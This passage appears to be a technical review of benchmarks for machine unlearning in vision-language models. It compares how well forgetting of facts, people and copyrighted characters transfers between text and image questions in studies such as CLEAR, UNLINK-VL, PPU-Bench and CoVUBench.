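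ReMem also includes a measure that doesn't require the model to write a fluent answer. For an attribute such as a job, let $A$ be the set of all jobs in the data and $a^*$ the person's true job. The researchers rank the jobs by how probable the model finds each one and compute

$$\text{Exposure} = 100 \times \frac{|A| - \text{Rank}(a^*)}{|A| - 1}$$

The score is 100 if the model ranks the true job first and 0 if it ranks it last. It would therefore show incomplete forgetting in a model that gives garbled answers but still ranks the true job first. Kwon and colleagues treat lower scores as better forgetting, but a model that was never trained on the person should average around 50. A score near 0 would mean that the model still has enough information about the true job to rank it last consistently.

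### Text, images or both in CLEAR

In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) question whether results on harmful requests apply to forgetting people. They argue that the datasets Chakraborty and colleagues used were designed for safety training, which suppresses harmful output, and so may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

Their benchmark adds faces to TOFU, an existing text-only dataset about 200 invented authors. It contains 4,000 written question-answer pairs and 3,770 generated pictures with captions. The researchers trained a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 7B on all of this data, then made it unlearn 20 of the authors using text alone, pictures alone or both. A "gold" model trained without those 20 authors represents ideal forgetting.

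Each cell in the table gives a score for retained authors, which should stay high, and one for forgotten authors, which should fall. Both scores combine several measures of how well the model reproduces or recognises correct answers. The original model scored 0.51 for retained authors and 0.35 for forgotten ones, and the gold model scored 0.51 and 0.19.

| Method | Text | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
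| NPO | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.47 / 0.28 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.50 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.33 |
| LLMU | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.48 / 0.33 |
| SCRUB | 0.51 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.51 / 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

LLMU is a version of Yao and colleagues' method that uses "I don't know" in place of random answers. SCRUB trains the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself on retained examples and to differ from those outputs on forget examples.

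Text-only unlearning mostly failed here. Among the methods that preserved retained knowledge well, only NPO lowered the forget score, closing 38% of the gap between the original model and the gold model. DPO on pictures closed 75%. Text-only training with LLMU left the forget score in CLEAR slightly higher than before, even though LLMU's loss has the same three parts as the loss that transferred well for harmful requests.

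However, the text and picture data in CLEAR differ in content as well as modality. The written questions are about an author's life and books, while a typical caption gives the author's name and describes a scene, such as the author smiling in front of a market in Lagos. Captioning is part of the multimodal model's evaluation, and a model could forget where an author was born and still caption the author's picture. Poor transfer in this test is therefore weaker evidence that text-only unlearning fails on images than it would be if both versions tested the same fact.

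The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may also explain some of the failures. Dontsov and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for every method. Chew and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method on LLaVA-1.5 and chose $10^{-6}$ for gradient ascent, $10^{-4}$ for SCRUB and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for "I don't know" training. By that standard, CLEAR's rate was ten times too high for gradient ascent, which destroyed the model, and ten and twenty times too low for the other two, which barely changed it. The rates aren't strictly comparable because the two teams used different LoRA settings.

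In another of their experiments, changing the learning rate shared by two methods reversed their ranking. At $10^{-5}$, RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget examples towards a random vector, clearly beat KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on retained examples. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL minimisation won by a wide margin. Either method could therefore have come out ahead in a benchmark that used one setting for all methods, depending on the rate chosen.

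CLEAR also doesn't check whether the unlearning in its text-only column worked on text. The closest evidence is a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B without vision, where DPO left the forget score unchanged at 0.42, so its failure on pictures may have nothing to do with transfer. "I don't know" training, at the same learning rate, lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.24, matching the gold model. But the same training on text did not lower the LLaVA model's forget score in the multimodal test. This is CLEAR's best evidence that forgetting in text can fail to reach pictures, though it comes from two different models and the difference in content remains.

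According to the abstract, unlearning from both modalities together works better than unlearning from one. The table supports this only for LLMU and "I don't know" training, where the gains over pictures alone are 0.04 and 0.02. DPO did better with pictures alone, and NPO destroyed the model when it used both. The paper also reports some of these scores inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives LLMU's forget score after joint unlearning as 0.25 instead of 0.33, and DPO's as 0.22 instead of 0.28, so differences of a few hundredths between types of data are too small to interpret.

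The pictures may also add to this instability. *MMUnlearner* (2025), a paper on an unlearning method, reports that CLEAR's generated pictures of the same author are too inconsistent. A model may then learn unstable visual features for that author, which makes the effect of unlearning unpredictable.

### Whether rankings carry over

Dontsov and colleagues also tested whether the methods that do well on text alone or faces alone do well in a multimodal model. They report rank correlations with the multimodal results of 0.7 for text and 0.2 for faces, where 1 would mean the methods ranked in the same order. They conclude that tests in one modality predict multimodal performance poorly.

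These correlations are weak evidence. The text comparison covers only six methods, so a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The face comparison covers only five, and its results come from ResNet-18, a small image network with no language model. Its SCRUB figure is for a version adapted for face recognition. The correlations therefore compare different models as well as different modalities.

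The text figure also doesn't follow from the published forget scores. Ranking the six methods by those scores gives a correlation of about −0.3, mainly because RMU has the worst forget score on text and the best in the multimodal model. RMU's multimodal forget score is 0.00 only because it destroyed the model, which also scores 0.00 on retained authors. Ranking RMU last in the multimodal model instead raises the correlation to about 0.6.

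RMU failed in the multimodal model, as the paper reports, but it also failed on text, in a different way. The paper presents RMU as working on text, yet it raised the forget score there from 0.42 to 0.59, which means the model reproduced the targeted answers better than before.

### Gone in one modality, present in the other

An average over text and picture questions can hide a large difference between them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *UMU-Bench* to measure this difference. It contains 653 profiles, as many as MLLMU-Bench, and presents the same knowledge in a text version and a version with a picture. They found that existing methods commonly remove knowledge in one modality and leave it in the other, which they call modality misalignment. UNLINK-VL reports that *UMU-Bench* covers unlearning from text, from pictures with text, and from a mixture.

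Chew and colleagues show how large the difference can be with their benchmark, GEMMU, which mainly uses real people and things that the models already knew. The table gives the percentage drop from starting performance on new questions about forgotten subjects. GADiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: with picture / text only | Qwen3-VL-8B: with picture / text only |
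|---|---|---|
| RMU | 95.3 / 12.8 | 96.2 / 1.9 |
| SCRUB | 77.3 / 15.2 | 97.5 / 58.5 |
| GADiff | 92.9 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 86.1 |
| KL minimisation | 45.0 / 71.3 | 2.4 / 3.1 |

After RMU, Qwen3-VL can hardly answer anything about a forgotten landmark from a photograph, but it answers almost as well as before when given the landmark's name. Chew and colleagues infer that RMU cuts the link between appearance and knowledge, while GADiff removes the knowledge itself. GADiff also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on retained subjects from 72% to 48% on multiple-choice questions with pictures.

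Whether RMU's result is a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. In *UMU-Bench*, it would be clear misalignment. But Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, define success as this same outcome, in which the model fails the question with the picture but still answers the one with the name. They train only the encoder and connector, so the answers to typed questions can't change. That may suit someone who doesn't want strangers to identify them from a photograph, but it wouldn't help someone who wants their home address deleted, because anyone who knows their name could still ask the model for it.

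Even a model that fails both versions may not have forgotten the person. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't test whether the separate pieces of information that remain can together identify the person. A model might no longer give Carlos Solano's job when shown his face or told his name, yet still name him when asked which marine biologist in San Diego owns a turtle called Shelly.

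### Freshly taught facts are easier to remove

Teaching a model about invented people lets researchers control what it learns, but these new facts may behave differently from facts learned in its original training. Chew and colleagues tested this by applying NPO with identical settings to real faces and invented people, and to real and invented landmarks. In both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, performance on the invented subjects dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

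They also give a mathematical argument. If a model learned a fact through recent fine-tuning, undoing the change in its weights removes the fact and restores the earlier model with its knowledge intact. If the model learned the fact in its original training, there is no such earlier model to restore. Suppose unlearning must lower the score on the target fact by $\gamma$, and moving the weights by one unit can lower it by at most $K$. The weights must then move by at least $\gamma/K$.

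Next, suppose that a move of length $d$ improves other knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and harms it by at least $\mu d^2/2$. For a long enough move the harm is larger than the improvement, and the net loss of other knowledge satisfies

$$\text{loss} \geq \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

This is positive whenever $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$. The experiment is better evidence than the proof, because the proof relies mainly on the assumption of quadratic harm, which presupposes that facts from the original training are entangled with other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that the result holds only under their conditions.

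In MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR, undoing the fine-tuning would also erase the profiles the model should retain, because it learned them in the same fine-tuning as those it should forget. Gradient ascent may have done something close to this in MLLMU-Bench, where LLaVA's performance dropped about as much on the 475 people it should have remembered as on the 25 it should have forgotten. But that can't fully explain the drop, because LLaVA also got worse at answering questions about celebrities, whom it hadn't learned about from that fine-tuning.

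## Real-world facts: text-only forgetting mostly fails on images

UNLINK-VL tests unlearning on facts the models already knew, which avoids the problem of freshly taught facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues chose 250 people, places and works that the models recognise both by name and from a picture, then made the models unlearn facts about them, either from text alone or from text with images. On Qwen3-VL-8B, text-only unlearning cut accuracy on the forgotten facts by 30% on average when the question named the subject, but by only 9% when it showed a picture. Unlearning with images cut accuracy by 31% on questions that showed a picture and 19% on questions that named the subject. Forgetting of facts therefore transferred better from images to text than from text to images, the opposite of what Balaji and colleagues concluded for harmful content.

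Even the 9% probably overstates the transfer. Text-only unlearning lowered accuracy on image questions about retained facts by about as much.

### How the benchmark pairs its questions

Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading). Qwen3-VL-8B generated training statements from such facts for both Qwen models, and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B generated its own. Human reviewers corrected errors in the questions and checked that each picture showed the right subject.

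The training example about Taylor Swift gives her birthplace and describes the town as an important place in her personal history. The multimodal version replaces her name with a photograph, and the multimodal test questions do the same with different photographs.

There are four test sets:

- The Forget Set has 11,906 direct questions about the 250 targets.
- The Rewrite Set asks the same number of questions in other words.
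- The Multi-Hop Set has 3,398 questions that link two facts.
- The Retain Set has 20,351 questions about 500 other subjects, on knowledge close to what the model should forget.

Liu and colleagues trained with gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and refusal training, applying each method once to all the weights and once with LoRA. Most runs made three passes through 13,173 examples, or about 40,000 examples counting repeats. Chakraborty and colleagues used only about 2,000 harmful examples in their text-only run, so too little training probably doesn't explain the weak transfer here. The training sets contain no facts the model should retain, so nothing in them helps preserve related knowledge.

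The researchers treat the Qwen3-VL-8B results as representative and put Llama's in an appendix. The figures below are all for Qwen3-VL.

### One run in full

NPO with full training forgot the most. The table shows its accuracy on the Forget Set, in percent, for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Setting | Before | After | Fall in points | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T→T | 85.1 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 41.5% |
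| T→M | 82.6 | 71.0 | 11.6 | 14.0% |
| M→M | 82.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 45.3% |
| M→T | 85.1 | 62.9 | 22.2 | 26.1% |

For the model that unlearned from text, the transfer penalty is

$$\frac{85.1 - 49.8}{85.1} - \frac{82.6 - 71.0}{82.6} = 41.5\% - 14.0\% \approx 27.4 \text{ points}$$

and for the model that unlearned from images,

$$\frac{82.6 - 45.2}{82.6} - \frac{85.1 - 62.9}{85.1} = 45.3\% - 26.1\% \approx 19.2 \text{ points}$$

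After text-only unlearning, the model answers half of typed questions correctly, but 71% of questions asked with a photograph, so testing it only with typed questions would overstate how much it has forgotten. Poor recognition of the pictures can't explain much of this gap, because before unlearning the model did almost as well with a picture as with a name.

### The other methods and the larger model

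The same calculation for all eight runs on Qwen3-VL-8B gives these values, with relative forgetting in percent and the penalties in percentage points.

| Method | T→T | T→M | Penalty | M→M | M→T | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, full | 35.3 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 36.6 | 21.5 | 15.1 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 21.0 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| DPO, full | 30.8 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 32.2 | 19.6 | 12.6 |
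| DPO, LoRA | 19.5 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 18.8 | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| NPO, full | 41.5 | 14.0 | 27.4 | 45.3 | 26.1 | 19.2 |
| NPO, LoRA | 27.1 | 8.7 | 18.4 | 29.3 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| Refusal training, full | 37.8 | 12.1 | 25.7 | 40.9 | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 25.0 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 26.8 | 16.8 | 10.0 |

The penalty averages 21.2 points from text to images and 12.2 points from images to text. It is larger from text to images in every run, regardless of the objective, although the objective does change how much the model forgets.

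The penalty alone can mislead when two runs forgot different amounts. DPO with LoRA has the smallest penalty from text to images, 15.9 points, but only because it forgot little. Of its forgetting on typed questions, 19% carried over to image questions. NPO with full training has the largest penalty, yet 34% of its forgetting carried over, the highest text-to-image share of any run. From images to text, the share is between 58% and 66% in all eight runs. By both measures, forgetting transfers better from images to text than from text to images.

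A larger model made little difference. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-32B with LoRA only, and its penalties were 14.0 to 16.2 points from text to images and 6.3 to 10.3 points from images to text. With LoRA, the 8B model's penalties were 15.9 to 18.4 and 6.4 to 10.6 points. The 32B model's slightly smaller penalties mostly reflect weaker unlearning, since it also forgot less on typed questions. The share of forgetting that transferred from text to images was 20% to 34%, about the same as before.

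### Whether text-only unlearning singled out its targets

The Retain Set helps distinguish forgetting from general damage. The table below is calculated from the accuracies in the paper's main results table. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy on forgotten facts, then on retained facts, in percentage points.

| Method | T→T | T→M | M→T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, full | 30.0 / 19.1 | 8.4 / 17.0 | 18.3 / 17.3 |
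| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 17.9 / 10.9 | 3.6 / 8.0 | 11.6 / 8.6 |
| DPO, full | 26.2 / 10.7 | 6.8 / 7.9 | 16.7 / 8.5 |
| DPO, LoRA | 16.6 / 5.2 | 3.0 / 2.1 | 10.5 / 3.1 |
| NPO, full | 35.3 / 14.9 | 11.6 / 11.9 | 22.2 / 12.5 |
| NPO, LoRA | 23.1 / 8.5 | 7.2 / 5.3 | 15.9 / 5.7 |
| Refusal training, full | 32.2 / 12.2 | 10.0 / 9.1 | 20.8 / 9.9 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 21.3 / 6.9 | 5.8 / 3.2 | 14.3 / 4.0 |

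On typed questions, NPO with full training lowered the model's score by 35.3 points on forgotten facts and 14.9 on retained ones, so it clearly affected the targeted facts more. On image questions, the same model lost 11.6 points on forgotten facts and 11.9 on retained ones. Text-only unlearning made the model worse at answering questions about pictures, but by about the same amount on the subjects it was supposed to forget as on the others.

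The remaining runs had similar results. In four of the eight, the model lost more on retained facts than on forgotten ones when asked with a picture. In the other four, it lost 0.9 to 2.6 points more on forgotten facts. Gradient ascent did worst, losing about twice as much on retained facts as on forgotten ones.

Image unlearning was still selective when the researchers tested it on text. Averaged over the eight runs, M→T lowered scores by about 16 points on forgotten facts and 9 on retained ones. Gradient ascent with full training was again the exception, lowering both scores by almost the same amount.

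The side effects of text-only unlearning thus transferred to images much better than the forgetting did. The average loss on forgotten facts fell from 25 points with typed questions to 7 with image questions, while the average loss on retained facts fell only from 11 to 8. A general weakening of factual knowledge would produce this pattern even if the forgetting itself didn't transfer at all.

This reading is somewhat uncertain because the retained facts are close to the forgotten ones, so part of the loss on them may be the unlearning spreading to related subjects. The two sets also contain different questions, which may not be equally easy to disrupt. The Forget Set covers only 250 subjects, so differences of a point or less mean little. But the 32B model shows the same pattern. On image questions after text-only unlearning, its loss on forgotten facts was between 5.2 points smaller and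 1.8 points larger than its loss on retained facts.

Unlearning left the models' ability to process images largely intact but reduced their knowledge of what the images showed. After LoRA training, the 8B model's score on MME stayed within 0.6% of the original, and its score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, changed by at most half a point. The largest drop was on ScienceQA, where gradient ascent lowered the score from 74.3 to about 68.5 in both the text and the image version.

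Switching from LoRA to full training on text doesn't help either. It lowered T→M accuracy on forgotten facts by another 3.8 to 4.8 points, depending on the method, but it also lowered accuracy on retained facts by another 5.8 to 9.0. On typed questions, the same switch lowered accuracy more on forgotten facts than on retained ones with every method.

### Reworded and two-hop questions

Rewording a question recovered some of the answers after both text-only and image unlearning, so part of the forgetting was tied to the form of the question. After text-only NPO with full training, the 8B model answered 49.8% of the direct typed questions correctly and 55.6% of the reworded ones, even though it had scored slightly lower on the reworded ones before unlearning. After image unlearning, the gap on image questions was wider, with 45.2% correct on direct questions and 53.8% on reworded ones.

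The asymmetry between text and images remains when the questions are reworded. In the same runs, relative forgetting on these questions was 32% within either modality, 13% from text to images, and 19% from images to text.

The two-hop questions follow a chain of two facts in Wikidata. For example, one could ask which state Taylor Swift's birthplace is in. Text-only NPO reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 53.1% on typed two-hop questions, but only from 66.9% to 61.8% on those with a picture. Image unlearning reduced accuracy to 57.8% on the typed questions and 50.7% on those with a picture.

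Liu and colleagues count correct answers to these two-hop questions as a sign that the model can recover a forgotten fact by reasoning. This is true of some of the questions, but a model could correctly name Pennsylvania as Taylor Swift's home state without being able to retrieve the town. A correct two-hop answer is weaker evidence than a correct answer to a reworded question, which asks for the forgotten fact itself.

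### The eight answers about Taylor Swift

The paper prints each model version's answer about Taylor Swift's birthplace. When the question was typed, none of the eight versions that unlearned from text answered West Reading. Some answers were a form of "I don't know," and others were wrong or vague, such as Lancaster or the USA.

When the question included her photograph, three of the eight versions answered West Reading, and two more answered Reading, Pennsylvania, the city next to it. One said the United States. Only the two versions with refusal training gave no part of the correct answer. One of them said it didn't know, and the other answered Canada.

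The eight versions that unlearned from photographs never named the town, whether the question was typed or came with a picture. However, image-to-text transfer was incomplete over the whole Forget Set, where the same versions still answered between 63% and 75% of typed questions correctly. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that multimodal unlearning "remains effective under textual evaluation", but that is true only in comparison with text-to-image transfer.

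A wrong answer can be weak evidence of forgetting. When asked in text for her birthplace after image unlearning, one version answered Philadelphia, which is in the correct state.

### When image unlearning stops at the face

Forgetting doesn't always transfer from images to text as well as it did in UNLINK-VL. *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also used facts the models already knew, taken from the Wikipedia biographies of 500 public figures. It trained the models to forget these facts using examples with images, then tested the models with and without an image. It didn't include text-only unlearning, so its results cover only transfer from images to text.

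The benchmark sets three tasks. In complete unlearning, the model should forget everything about some of the people (30% in the main results). In selective unlearning, it should forget the sensitive facts about each person and keep the rest. In personalised unlearning, three language models vote on which facts each person would want removed. The table gives percentage accuracy on the facts to be forgotten for Qwen3-VL-8B with GADiff, which also trains on a retain set. Guang and colleagues propose BAO as an addition.

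| Task | Questions with an image | Questions in text only |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.4 → 14.0 | 60.0 → 62.3 |
| Selective | 65.3 → 34.8 | 60.2 → 31.2 |
| Personalised | 62.5 → 58.9 | 57.5 → 52.7 |
| Personalised, with BAO | 62.5 → 23.5 | 57.5 → 32.3 |

After complete unlearning, the model could hardly answer any questions about the forgotten people from their pictures, but it answered typed questions slightly better than before. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern. Its score fell from 62.7% to 10.7% with the image and stayed near 63% without it. Guang and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly suppressed the link from a face to an identity and left the facts intact. Other photographs of the same people brought back more of the forgotten knowledge in this task than in the other two, so the suppression was partly tied to the training pictures.

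In selective unlearning, the same method on the same model reduced accuracy about equally in both formats. The retain set is a plausible reason. In the complete task, a model can satisfy the training objective by no longer recognising 150 faces. In the selective task, it has to recognise each person to answer the retained questions about them, so the unlearning has to act on the individual facts.

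BAO, or boundary-aware optimisation, builds on this contrast within a person. Let $\ell(f)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the answer to a fact the model should forget, and $\ell(r)$ the same for a fact about the same person that it should keep. BAO adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{boundary}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; m - (\ell(f) - \ell(r))\right)\right]$$

The researchers set the margin to $m = 1.5$, so the loss reaches zero once each token of the forgotten answer is, on average, about 4.5 times less probable than a token of the retained one. With this loss, a method that had barely worked on the personalised task produced forgetting that extended to text. The overlap between the model's generated answers and the correct ones fell from 0.63 to 0.21 with the image and from 0.69 to 0.22 without it. Accuracy on retained facts dropped by less than a point in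 both formats.

The retain set can't fully explain the difference between the two benchmarks. UNLINK-VL's training data contains no retained facts, yet forgetting still transferred to text. Guang and colleagues also ran plain gradient ascent, which has no retain set either, on the complete task. Qwen3-VL-8B then gave garbled answers to image questions but scored as well as before on typed multiple-choice questions. The finding that forgetting transfers better from images to text is therefore consistent within UNLINK-VL, but it depends on conditions that nobody has yet identified.

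### Wording that changes along with the image

UNLINK-VL controls the fact and the relation carefully, but its typed questions always name Taylor Swift, while its multimodal questions show her photograph and never name her. If text-only unlearning breaks only the link from her name to the fact, it won't affect questions that show her photograph instead. Unlearning from images doesn't use her name, so any change must involve the picture, the model's knowledge of the person, or the answer itself. Typed questions also depend on the last two, which could explain why unlearning transferred better from images to text.

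Two more tests would help separate the effects of the name and the image. The first would give the text-unlearned model a typed question that describes Taylor Swift without naming her, perhaps by her albums. If the model answered as often as it does with her photograph, this would suggest that forgetting fails mainly because the name is missing, and that the image matters little. The second would show the photograph and also give the name. If the model still failed to answer, adding a picture would not be enough to recover the fact.

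*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that a missing name isn't the only obstacle. The models had to produce a name from either a written description or a picture, so neither kind of question supplied it. For a model that had learned the names from pictures, unlearning on descriptions mostly lowered accuracy on descriptions and did little to accuracy on pictures. For another model that had learned them from descriptions, unlearning on pictures affected answers about pictures more than answers about descriptions. In this experiment, forgetting transferred poorly when the model unlearned a fact in a different modality from the one in which it had learned it.

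That result doesn't fully carry over to UNLINK-VL. Models probably learn facts such as a singer's birthplace mostly from text, yet text-only unlearning left most answers intact when the questions came with photographs. Perhaps, when given a photograph, the language model retrieves the fact through an internal pathway that bypasses what unlearning changed.

The training may also have put image-to-text transfer at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues attached LoRA to every linear module that supported it. If this included the image encoder and the connector, unlearning with images could change parts of the model that typed questions never use. Some of the 12.2-point penalty from images to text would then come from changes to those parts, and forgetting inside the language model would transfer even better than the results suggest.

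Another limit is that forgetting was partial even when the training and test formats matched. After the strongest text-only run, the model still answered half of the typed questions correctly, and after the weakest it answered 68.5% correctly. The share of forgetting that transferred to images tended to be higher in runs that forgot more, so a method that removed nearly all the typed answers might also transfer better. It might equally do more damage, since full training already lowered accuracy on image questions about retained facts by 8 to 17 points.

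## Copyrighted characters, logos and real people

After text-only unlearning, the models in UNLINK-VL still answered most questions that came with a photograph. Studies of copyrighted characters and personal profiles also find that unlearned models often stop answering one kind of question about a fact but still answer another. However, the forget sets in these studies contain either only questions with images or a mix of image and text-only questions, so a gap between the two kinds does not measure transfer from text to images. The results do show which kinds of question can still elicit a fact after unlearning.

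### Invented characters and logos

Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026), in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, built CoVUBench to test whether a model can forget copyrighted characters and logos. To avoid using real ones, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent 20, each with its own look and details such as a personality or a main ability. They checked them against trademark databases and ran reverse image searches. An image generator drew each one in different scenes, from different angles and as merchandise, such as an action figure or a T-shirt print. Some of the 2,420 questions name the character in text, while others show it and ask, for example, about the ability of "the character shown in the image".

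The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-Phi-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on this material until both models gave more than 99% of the key words in the correct answers. In MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA had learned only a fraction of the profiles before unlearning began. A wrong answer after unlearning is therefore better evidence of forgetting in CoVUBench than in MLLMU-Bench.

Kwon and colleagues used six metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. The first three serve the copyright holder and the last three the company that runs the model:

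- Efficacy is the share of key words missing from answers to the forget set.
- Generality is the same share for new questions and new pictures of the forgotten characters.
- Divergence is the distance in meaning between the model's answers and the correct ones, according to a sentence-embedding model.
- Fluency is the overlap in wording with the correct answers about retained characters.
- Specificity is the share of key words present in answers about retained characters.
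- Capability is the average accuracy on two general tests, POPE and MMBench.

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after unlearning 5% of the training data.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Divergence | Fluency | Specificity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82.1 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 93.6 | 74.5 |
| KL minimisation | 72.1 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 95.1 | 74.8 |
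| NPO | 42.5 | 39.2 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 78.3 |
| DPO | 11.3 | 10.2 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 98.5 | 79.5 |
| GADiff | 7.5 | 10.7 | 94.5 | 53.8 | 98.5 | 78.2 |

Gradient ascent and KL minimisation erased the most, but their efficacy dropped substantially when a question used a picture instead of a name. The gap was smaller for NPO. GADiff and DPO had almost no gap because they erased almost nothing in either format. Gradient ascent must still have had a considerable effect on image questions. Its overall efficacy was 82, so if the forget set held equal numbers of text and image questions, it removed at least 64% of the key words on the image questions.

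Kwon and colleagues conclude that current methods probably cut the link from the name to the facts and leave the visual concept in place. The forget set was sampled from training data that included both image and text questions. In this benchmark, image questions were therefore harder to unlearn even when the models trained on them directly. In UNLINK-VL, by contrast, image unlearning worked about as well on image questions as text unlearning did on text questions.

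The names may explain part of the difference. Typed questions in CoVUBench refer to a character by a code such as VLUBC000, which is unlikely to appear anywhere else in a model's training data. The model can learn to respond to that one string, whereas the pictures change from one question to the next.

The divergence column looks wrong. By this score, GADiff's answers are the furthest from the correct ones, even though they still contain more than 90% of the key words. Kwon and colleagues interpret the high scores of GADiff, DPO and NPO as a sign that the models learned a superficial way of refusing. But a refusal would contain none of the key words, so efficacy would also be high. The scores make sense if the column reports similarity instead of distance, which would mean that GADiff and DPO kept giving the correct answers.

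The damage from forgetting is also less clear than the researchers suggest. Fluency was about 78 before unlearning, and they describe its drop after gradient ascent as catastrophic. But fluency was almost as low after GADiff, which had erased very little. After gradient ascent, the model still gave 94% of the key words about retained characters, so it had kept the facts and lost mostly the wording of its answers. Larger forget sets did make the model collapse. When the researchers unlearned 20% of the data, gradient ascent, KL minimisation and NPO erased everything, and fluency and specificity fell to zero.

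All five methods used the same learning rate, which Chew and colleagues say can make comparisons unfair. On the smaller LLaVA-Phi-3B, GADiff had an efficacy of 46, close to gradient ascent's 48, so its failure on the larger model may be due more to the settings than to the method.

### Public figures by face and by name

In PPU-Bench, Guang and colleagues trained models on images to forget public figures. The gap was reversed, with complete unlearning suppressing answers about the picture but not answers to typed questions.

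The benchmark pairs each typed question with a version that replaces the person's name with "the person in the image" or a similar phrase. The researchers chose people from a YouGov fame ranking and kept only questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could already answer reasonably well, which left 12,167 pairs.

Making the model forget more people did not extend the effect to text. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B with GADiff on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people.

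| Share of people forgotten | Questions with an image | Questions in text only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.4% → 46.2% | 63.8% → 64.2% |
| 15% | 61.2% → 7.3% | 60.7% → 62.5% |
| 30% | 60.4% → 14.0% | 60.0% → 62.3% |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model was not guessing when it got the two lowest image scores. One option was always "I don't know" or "None of the above", and the model may have learned to choose it whenever an image showed one of these faces.

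NPO made typed answers worse for both forgotten and retained people. With 5% of the people forgotten, the overlap between the model's typed answers and the correct ones fell from 0.73 to 0.37 for forgotten people and from 0.75 to 0.37 for retained ones. In the forget-set results alone, this damage would look like forgetting that had transferred from images to text.

The suppression also depended on which photographs were used. On Gemma 3 12B, GADiff cut the overlap for image questions from 0.64 to 0.10, but the overlap was about 0.35 with other photographs of the same people.

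When asked to forget only sensitive facts, most of the stronger methods lowered accuracy both with and without an image. On multiple-choice questions, KL minimisation cut accuracy from 65.3% to 35.4% with an image and from 60.2% to 45.3% without one. Only its free-form answers showed a wide gap between the formats, with overlap falling from 0.63 to 0.30 on image questions but only from 0.69 to 0.64 on text-only ones.

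A model can still recognize a person's face after unlearning a fact about them. In one example from this task, a model was shown a picture of Marlon Brando after unlearning with GADiff and asked what he supported in 1963 regarding civil rights. It named him correctly but said he had not publicly supported any specific position, although he had joined the March on Washington. Guang and colleagues label the answer "safe" because it does not reveal the target fact, but it is a false statement about a real person.

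### Identifying a person from what remains

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* introduced a benchmark that goes beyond paired questions. It tests whether someone can still identify a forgotten person, or work out facts about them, by approaching from another side. Its 60 invented people have faces, fingerprints, documents and friends. Models learned them from 10,050 questions, 92% of which included an image, and then unlearned one or five of the people. The 4,860 test questions fall into four groups:

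- Attribute questions ask for a detail, such as an address, given a name, face or fingerprint.
- Identity questions ask who the person is, given a detail, a picture or a document, sometimes with the name masked.
- Binding questions show two pieces of evidence about one person and ask whether they belong together.
- Reconstruction questions combine clues, for example by asking about a friend of the person in a picture.

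The table shows the percentage of correct answers about five forgotten people. "Untrained" is the original model, which never learned about them. The unlearning method is a version of *MMUnlearner* that updates only the language model.

| Questions | Qwen3-VL-4B: untrained / trained / unlearned | Qwen3-VL-8B: untrained / trained / unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 10.5 / 98.6 / 44.8 | 8.1 / 98.6 / 14.3 |
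| Identity | 20.9 / 70.0 / 49.1 | 13.6 / 70.0 / 20.0 |
| Reconstruction | 24.4 / 71.1 / 75.6 | 28.9 / 71.1 / 33.3 |

On the 4B model, unlearning more than halved correct answers to attribute questions but did not reduce reconstruction. The researchers see the same pattern in the 8B model, because it still answered 33% of reconstruction questions but only 14% of attribute questions. However, the untrained 8B model scored 29% on reconstruction without knowing anything about these people, so little of what the model had learned was still recoverable through reconstruction questions. Unlearning also lowered the 8B model's accuracy on attributes of retained people from 100% to 64%, compared with 94% for the 4B model.

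Reconstruction may still be possible partly because the forgotten people have friends in the retain set. If a retained profile records such a friendship, training on the retain set can preserve that link. Removing it would also mean forgetting something about the retained person.

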